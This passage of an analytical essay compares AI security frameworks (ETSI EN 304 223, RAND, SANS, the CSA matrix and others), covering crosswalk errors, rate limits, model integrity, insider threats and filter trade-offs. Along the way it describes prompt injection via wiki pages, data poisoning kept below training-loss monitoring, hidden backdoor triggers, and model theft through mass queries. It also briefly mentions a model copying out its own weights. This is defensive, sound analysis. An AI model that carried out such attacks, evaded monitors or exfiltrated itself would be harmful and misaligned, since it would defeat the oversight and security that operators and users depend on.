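Bregkou's ratings don't depend only on her counts. AIUC-1 gets the same rating as ISO/IEC 42001 with less than half as many full matches. She explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps are on subjects like physical security, which it leaves to ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 by design. This is reasonable, but she doesn't make the same allowance for the AI Act and NIST's framework, which she says also leave out infrastructure security by design.

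One way to treat the frameworks equally is to ignore every control with a full gap. Of the remaining controls, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 60%, AIUC-1 49%, the AI Act 31% and NIST's framework 13%. The order of the ratings stays the same, and AIUC-1 is closer to the ISO standard than to the Act, so its "High" rating is defensible.

The 59% for ISO/IEC 42001 also looks generous given that Bregkou describes the standard's control objectives as high-level and says that the matrix specifies how to put them into practice. A high-level objective can't fully cover a detailed control, but it can cover a vague one, and many of the matrix's controls are vague.

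AIC4 has the highest score by a wide margin. Bregkou attributes this to a shared foundation of cloud security controls that both organisations extended to AI, so the overlap here seems to reflect a common origin more than anything else.

### Checking an unofficial crosswalk

Open Security Architecture compared version 1.0.3 of the CSA matrix with NIST's SP 800-53. It estimates that SP 800-53 covers, on average, 74.4% of each of the matrix's 243 controls. This figure can't be compared directly with the 7% for NIST's risk framework because the two measure different things. Open Security Architecture rates only 37 controls (15%) as fully covered, which means an estimated coverage of at least 85%.

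The control texts in Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) make it possible to check a sample of the entries. The numbers and titles of the controls in this table are the same in both versions of the matrix:

| Control | What CSA's text calls for | What the crosswalk describes |
|---|---|---|
| AIS-11, agent security boundaries | Setting limits for agents | Security of the machine-learning pipeline |
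| AIS-12, source code management | Version control and code review | Watching a running model for anomalies |
| AIS-13, AI sandboxing | Running tools and plugins in isolation | Testers attacking the model |
| AIS-15, prompt differentiation | Helping a model tell instructions from data | Fairness, explainability and human oversight |
| MDS-02, model artifact scanning | Scanning model files for vulnerabilities and attacks | Keeping a register of models |

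These errors are serious. A company looking in the AIS-15 entry for defences against prompt injection would find fairness testing instead. Of the 13 entries on model security, only the one on open models (MDS-12) clearly fits its title, and the one on training pipelines (MDS-01) fits loosely.

Renumbering explains very little of the mismatch between the descriptions and the control titles. The AIS-08 description reads more like API security, its title in version 1.1, than input validation, its newer title. But the AIS-09 description covers signing models and detecting altered weights, which matches neither its old title nor its new one. Open Security Architecture repeats several of these descriptions in the copy on its newer site.

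Open Security Architecture also maps the wrongly described controls to the wrong NIST controls. It links model signing (MDS-09) to two controls on processing personal data and one on general engineering principles, and its crosswalk never lists CM-14, the control on signed software. It also links data poisoning prevention (DSP-21) to a policy on personal data.

Entries on ordinary IT security are generally much better. For example, the crosswalk correctly matches clock synchronisation to NIST's control on time stamps, and least privilege to AC-06. Because such controls make up most of the matrix, the average can look sensible even if the AI entries are wrong. If 20 entries that deserved zero had each received 50%, correcting them would lower the average only from 74.4% to 70.3%.

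Open Security Architecture calls its scores informed estimates and says qualified assessors should validate them before anyone uses them for compliance. For the AI-specific controls, a company would do better to work from the two texts rather than from the scores.

### Comparing frameworks through one of them

West, Hubbard and Friedman compare operational and political documents in a study for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group. The operational documents are ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and Singapore's AI Verify testing framework. The political ones include White House executive orders and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain.

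Researchers who compared the documents found that they have much in common and concluded that they complement one another. The researchers also say that the existing literature rarely compares technical controls, which may be why so much of the available evidence comes from organisations that publish frameworks themselves.

The study sorts the material under the four functions of NIST's risk framework: govern, map, measure and manage. This makes very different documents comparable, but NIST's framework is also one of the documents being compared, so it fits the headings perfectly. A measure that fits none of them is easy to overlook. The headings are also so broad that a diplomatic declaration and a certifiable standard can both appear under "govern", even though only the standard sets out what a company should do.

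A list of attacks would be a more neutral basis for a crosswalk. Each row would name an attack, such as indirect prompt injection, and each cell would list the controls in one framework that would stop the attack or limit the damage. Two frameworks that both mention "input validation" would then count as agreeing only if their controls worked against the same attack.

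## Where the frameworks diverge

Two frameworks can include the same control but require very different amounts of work. The frameworks differ most in how specific their wording is, how they classify controls, how they define model integrity, which attackers they address, who has to act, and what counts as proof.

### Specific and general wording

ETSI EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures" (5.2.2-1). RAND's guide specifies multifactor authentication for all access to cloud data (CC.ACA-2). If the engineers behind the support assistant log in to their cloud storage with only a password, they clearly fall short of RAND's guide. Under EN 304 223, the company could review the arrangement, decide that it fits its risk tolerance and record the reasons.

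ETSI's provision is worded more generally and covers training pipelines, models and APIs as well as data. RAND's control applies only to cloud data, so a password-only login to the program that starts training runs wouldn't violate it.

ETSI had little choice but to write a general standard, because it has to fit very different organisations. RAND wrote a practical guide that readers can adapt, so a rule that doesn't fit one reader does less harm.

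ETSI is sometimes more specific than RAND. To guard against poisoned data, RAND recommends that organisations "rigorously vet" their data vendors (D.TPS-1) but doesn't specify what that involves. ETSI at least recommends recording where public data came from and when it was collected, and a company could ask a vendor for the same details.

### The place of rate limits

The frameworks place rate limits in different categories. ETSI mentions them under infrastructure, as an example of how a developer can protect an API it offers to outsiders (5.2.2-2). Abugharbia and colleagues put them under input and output handling, and say only that organisations should consider them. RAND has a separate family for them, resource management (II.RMRL-1). OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* groups them with monitoring and access control.

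The frameworks also limit queries for different reasons. ETSI's limit is meant to stop attackers from reverse engineering a model or poisoning it quickly. RAND lists its limit as a defense against excessive resource use and denial of service, in which an attacker overloads a system, but not against model theft. A company that read only RAND might set a limit that does little against theft. For example, a limit of 60 queries a minute per account may keep a server from overloading, but it allows each account almost 2.6 million queries in 30 days. That could be enough to reconstruct the model, so the company would also need a cap over weeks or months.

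A reader can easily miss rate limiting in these frameworks. ETSI's provision applies only to APIs for external customers or collaborators, so it doesn't cover an assistant that only employees use, even though an intruder with an employee's password could send that assistant questions for hours. RAND leaves rate limits out of the tables in its baseline for live systems and lists them only in the longer appendix.

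### Three meanings of model integrity

ETSI requires developers to publish hashes of model components to detect altered files. RAND has a similar control that also includes digital signatures (MW.DIDV-2). Other provisions cover the training data, such as RAND's rule on vetting vendors. A few cover the model's behaviour. For example, Abugharbia and colleagues treat sudden changes in a model's answers, or a rise in how often it refuses requests, as possible signs of tampering.

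A check for one kind of integrity can miss a failure of another, as three events at the example company show:

| Event | Hash of the weights | Records of training data | Monitoring of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder replaces the weights | Reveals the change | No help | May reveal it |
| Someone plants text in the support records before fine-tuning | No help | May help trace it later | May miss it until the trigger phrase appears |
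| The company buys laptops the model knows nothing about | No help | No help | Shows worse answers, though nobody has attacked |

RAND mixes these meanings. It matches regular verification of the weights (MW.DIDV-1) to training data poisoning, but comparing hashes can't reveal poisoning. The control would help only if it included tests of the model's behaviour. RAND says the control keeps behaviour "consistent and trustworthy", but doesn't describe any such tests.

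RAND's development phase calls for a more direct control, monitoring the training loss (MT.TPMV-1). The loss measures how badly the model predicts its training data, so a large batch of strange text should make it jump. A careful attacker can avoid this by poisoning only a few examples. If one example in 10,000 is poisoned and has three times the normal loss, the average rises by only 0.02%, too little to notice.

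Which meaning a framework uses depends partly on what its readers can see. ETSI's hashes have to work between companies, and a buyer can check a hash without seeing the seller's data. The SANS guidelines are largely for organisations that run models. These organisations see the models' answers every day but may never see the training data.

### Which attackers the authors had in mind

ETSI lists attacks that developers and operators should consider, such as data poisoning and model inversion, in which someone infers training data from a model's answers (5.1.3-1), but it doesn't identify the attackers. RAND's report on frontier model weights starts with the attackers and bases its controls on them.

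It is hard to say whether a control is strong enough without specifying the attacker. Restricting access to the weights by role (MW.ACA-2) can stop a criminal who has stolen an ordinary employee's password, but not an administrator bribed by a foreign state. The draft SL5 standard therefore requires two people for any operation on the weights. That would be excessive for the support assistant, where a thief would gain only the effects of some light fine-tuning.

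RAND's baseline also restricts a language model's access to internal services "to mitigate insider threats" (II.NSS-2). This wording seems to treat the model as the insider, but RAND was probably thinking of a model that somebody has manipulated, not one that exceeds its task unprompted. Its explanation is mostly about insecure plugins and server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send requests on the attacker's behalf.

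The EU's Code of Practice defines insider threats more broadly, to include a model that copies out its own weights. That definition looks sensible after the intrusion at Hugging Face in July 2026. Restricting network access works against both human insiders and models.

RAND puts this restriction in the baseline only for internal systems. For public products, the baseline has only a general rule on minimum privileges (IE.ACA-2). Public products seem to need the restriction more, because a public assistant reads far more text from strangers.

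### Who has to act

If the cloud provider throws away a disk that still holds the company's fine-tuned weights, the frameworks differ on who should have prevented this. EN 304 223 has no separate role for cloud providers, so the responsibility stays with the company. The standard only recommends that the company's contracts with such providers support compliance (5.2.2-6). RAND has a control on destroying old hardware (COP.PIS-3), but lists it for organisations with their own machines.

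The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA) matrix gives the cloud provider its own role, separate from the company that adapts the model and the one that builds the application. It makes each application provider responsible for controls in its own infrastructure and products. This division is consistent with the CSA's years of writing guidance on cloud computing. RAND writes for teams protecting a system, and divides the work by asset and phase rather than by role.

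ETSI also includes end-users among those who "shall" protect sensitive data (5.2.1-4). Its definition of end-users covers consumers, so on a literal reading, someone who asks a shop's chatbot about an order has this duty even if they have never heard of the standard. Requiring the operator to tell users what to keep out of their prompts would be more reasonable. RAND does this through training (HT.STAP-4).

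These roles can also affect legal duties. ETSI notes that an operator can become a "provider" under the EU AI Act by changing a system. A company that considers itself only a customer could therefore take on much heavier duties by modifying a high-risk system.

### What counts as proof

Hodgson and colleagues' tool bases its advice on the user's own answers, so a company that claims its assistant never opens a ticket on somebody else's account doesn't have to prove it. This is fine for a tool that helps a company find its own weaknesses, since the company would gain nothing by lying.

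CSA needs stronger evidence because buyers rely on its registry. Its matrix calls for an independent assessment at least once a year (A&A-02), and its guidance on managing audits recommends both internal and external audit plans (A&A-05). CSA also calls for a plan to fix the problems auditors find, with follow-up checks that may include attacking the model again (A&A-06).

ETSI requires security tests before release, but only recommends independent testers (5.2.5-2.1). Even a good test leaves some doubt. Suppose testers make 500 attempts to open a ticket on another employee's account, and all of them fail. The highest success rate p that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

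(1 − p)⁵⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.6%

The true rate could therefore be as high as six in 1,000. This estimate also assumes that real attackers use the same kinds of attack as the testers. The pass rates in the Chinese standard have a similar limitation.

A regulator can demand evidence that a company would rather not provide. The EU's AI Office, for example, can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, but it lacks the staff to do this often.

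### The support assistant under four frameworks

The company could use EN 304 223, the RAND guide, SANS 1.3 or the CSA matrix to plan its work before it launches the assistant for its employees. It would be a developer and an operator under EN 304 223, and an application provider and a model provider under the CSA matrix.

The table shows the main tasks. RAND's column combines its baseline with its longer lists for each phase, and the SANS column contains recommendations.

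| Task | EN 304 223 | RAND guide | SANS 1.3 | CSA matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the downloaded model | Assess its risks and re-run evaluations (5.1.2-4, 5.2.3-3) | Verify hashes and signatures (MW.DIDV-2) | Attack it by hand to find weaknesses, then keep it in an internal library | Scan the files, check signatures, assess the risks of an open model (MDS-02, MDS-09, MDS-12) |
| Prepare the support records | Keep them in a separate environment (5.2.2-3) | Remove or disguise personal details (MT.PPT-1) | Sanitise or anonymise them | Prevent poisoning (DSP-21) |
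| Control access | Evaluate existing controls and choose measures (5.2.2-1) | Multifactor authentication, access by role (CC.ACA-1, CC.ACA-2) | Authenticate users, apply document permissions at retrieval | Restrict users and agents (IAM domain) |
| Limit the ticket function | Grant only necessary permissions (5.1.2-6) | Restrict the model's access to internal services (II.NSS-2) | Few tools, an allowlist, a check on each request | Set limits for agents (AIS-11) |
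| Check prompts and answers | Sanitise data and inputs during design (5.2.1-4.1) | Validate inputs, check answers for leaks (II.IVS-1, II.DPPC-3) | Filter prompts before and after retrieval, and filter answers | Validate inputs and outputs, help the model tell instructions from data (AIS-09, AIS-10, AIS-15) |
| Test the system | Security tests before deployment (5.2.5-1, 5.2.5-2) | Simulated attacks, penetration tests (E.ART-1, E.TE-2) | Attack the application and test the document database | Independent assessment yearly and after significant changes (A&A-02, A&A-03) |
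| Prepare for incidents | Write and test plans (5.2.2-5) | Let people report harmful answers (II.IRSO-2) | Log prompts, sources, answers and tool calls | Arrange fallbacks and service levels (MDS-11) |

RAND's baseline table for internal systems omits input validation, so a company that used only that table could launch without checking any prompts. Yet RAND says in the introduction to the same page that organisations should validate all model inputs, and it ranks input validation second, after monitoring, in its list for internal systems. The omission therefore looks like an oversight.

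The ranked list for the deployment phase has a similar gap. All six of RAND's controls there concern storing the weights, encrypting them and restricting access. The hash check, which would show whether someone has changed the weights, appears only in the appendix.

### Requirements that only one framework makes

Some requirements seem to appear in only one of the four frameworks. For example, ETSI requires the company to tell employees before it updates the model (5.2.3-4). This takes almost no effort and could help an investigation, because employees who know the date of an update can say whether strange answers started before or after it.

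RAND calls for a bug bounty, a reward for anyone who finds a way to make the model break its rules (II.IRSO-2). The bounty would cover even internal systems, where the company's own staff would look for flaws. Staff know which documents and functions are worth attacking, so they might find problems that outside testers miss.

SANS has the most detailed advice on protecting the database from which the system retrieves passages. Abugharbia and colleagues recommend a secure process for adding documents, a log of changes, and checks for unauthorised edits. These measures could stop an intruder from planting an instruction directly in the database. They would do less against a malicious employee with permission to edit the wiki, since the system would treat the planted instruction as an ordinary update.

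The matrix's most distinctive requirement is a yearly independent assessment. Under CSA's guidance, a new model deployment can also trigger an assessment before the annual one is due (A&A-03).

A company following all four frameworks would occasionally get conflicting advice. ETSI recommends giving end-users a detailed description of any threat that can't be resolved (5.1.3-2). Abugharbia and colleagues advise limiting who can see an AI bill of materials (a list of a system's models, datasets and other components) because the details help attackers. The company could warn employees that wiki pages can manipulate the assistant, and tell them what to look out for, without publishing the wording of a working attack.

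### How much filtering is enough

None of the four frameworks specifies how well a company's filters must perform. RAND calls for "strict" input validation but doesn't define "strict". ETSI requires checks without setting a target, and Abugharbia and colleagues say only that guardrails aren't infallible. CSA suggests tracking false positives and false negatives when correcting audit findings but doesn't specify how many are acceptable.

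It's hard to see how they could set a number. Take the earlier example of 10,000 requests a day, ten of them attacks, and suppose the company can choose between two settings for its filter:

| Setting | Attacks caught | Harmless requests flagged | Attacks missed per day | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 0.5% | 2 | 50 |
| Strict | 95% | 3% | 0.5 | 300 |

Each day, the strict setting stops 1.5 more attacks and causes 250 more false alarms. If each false alarm wastes €2 of staff time, the extra cost is €500 a day. The strict setting is worthwhile if a missed attack costs more than €500 / 1.5, or about €333, on average.

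A missed attack will often cost less if the assistant can only draft tickets for employees to submit. If it can reset passwords by itself, one attack could cost many thousands. The right amount of filtering depends on the permissions the company gives the assistant, so a framework that set one figure for every company would be wrong for many of them. The company also won't know how many attacks it receives, because it can count only the ones it notices.

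The frameworks also don't specify when a company can stop looking for a backdoor in a model it has downloaded. The company can re-run evaluations, scan the files and simulate attacks, but even after a year it could miss an unusual trigger phrase. A time limit would be easy to audit, but meeting it wouldn't show that the model is safe.

ETSI largely leaves the operator to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable (5.1.3-1.3), but the operator doesn't bear all of that risk. If an attacker reads an employee's medical details in an old support record, the harm falls on the employee, who may never have heard of the decision.

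### The case for one baseline

The obvious argument for a single baseline is cost. AI Standards Hub says that organisations can refer to EN 304 223 in their own policies, supplier requirements and procurement, and that the standard makes audit evidence easier to produce. Without a common reference, a software vendor may have to answer different questions for every customer.

Too much guidance is also a burden. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, refers to the "staggering volume of available information" on AI, not only on AI security. It responded by mapping recommendations to the phases of AI adoption and to the teams that would carry them out. A large company can pay somebody to sort guidance this way, but a company with two IT staff is more likely to pick the first framework it finds.

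A rough calculation gives an idea of the possible saving. Suppose that preparing evidence for one framework takes 20 days, and 12 of those days go into evidence that all four frameworks accept:

| Approach | Calculation | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare for four frameworks separately | 4 × 20 | 80 |
| Reuse the shared evidence | 12 + (4 × 8) | 44 |
| Follow one baseline | 20 | 20 |

Reusing evidence achieves 60% of the saving from a single baseline without abolishing any framework, assuming 12 days of shared evidence. With four days, it would achieve 20%, and the case for a single baseline would be much stronger. Nobody seems to have measured how much evidence the frameworks share.

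The other main argument for a common baseline is that it makes audits comparable. At present, a buyer can't easily compare a vendor that has used RAND's tool with one that has passed a CSA audit. ETSI says its standard sets "consistent baseline protections" that provide robust assurance across the supply chain. That claim is too strong for a standard worded so generally, because audits are comparable only if assessors also agree on what to test and what counts as a pass.

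Wired-Gov reported in January 2026 that the UK would update its Code of Practice to match the European Standard. Companies that work in both markets would then have one fewer document to compare.

### The case for several

Some controls are impossible or pointless for certain AI systems. CIS's *Securing the AI Ecosystem Begins at the Model Layer* says that different ways of hosting a model bring "radically different security obligations". A company that runs its own copy of a model can check the hash of the weights whenever a server loads them, but a customer of a hosted model can't access the weights and has to ask the provider for evidence instead.

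CIS thinks organisations can extend its existing controls to models by treating them like other software, with fixed versions, registries, integrity checks and a policy for retiring old models. This is good advice, but CIS's claim that it requires no "additional skillset or learning" is hard to believe, because someone who is good at patching servers doesn't necessarily know how to test a model for prompt injection.

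The US Department of Defense similarly wants owners of AI systems to set security objectives as early as possible, because the systems' missions vary. A model that schedules repairs and one that helps identify military targets may run on identical servers, but an attacker would put far more effort into manipulating the second.

A single baseline would have to suit both a shop with a chatbot and a laboratory with a frontier model. Requirements strict enough for the laboratory would be too expensive for the shop, while a laboratory that met requirements the shop could afford could still lose its model weights to a competent criminal group. RAND's study of governance lists proportionality among the principles that help security rules win acceptance, and a single set of strict requirements would not be proportionate.

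Consulting several frameworks also provides some protection against mistakes. For example, a company that reads the SANS guidelines as well as EN 304 223 is less likely to overlook prompt injection. This benefit is smaller than the number of frameworks suggests, because the frameworks borrow so much from one another.

Legal duties are the hardest to combine because a company can't choose which country's law applies. If it opened its assistant to the public in China, it would have to test which questions the assistant refuses, including questions about politics. The EU has no reason to adopt that test, and a baseline published by a European standards body gives China no reason to drop it. The company's security team could still keep all its evidence in one place.

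The argument for a common baseline is strongest for controls that depend little on the system, such as multifactor authentication for administrators, an asset inventory and a tested incident plan. A shop and a laboratory both need these, and an assessor can check them in much the same way. The argument is weakest for filters, limits on agents and defences against attacks by states, because the right amount of protection depends on what the system can do and who wants to attack it.
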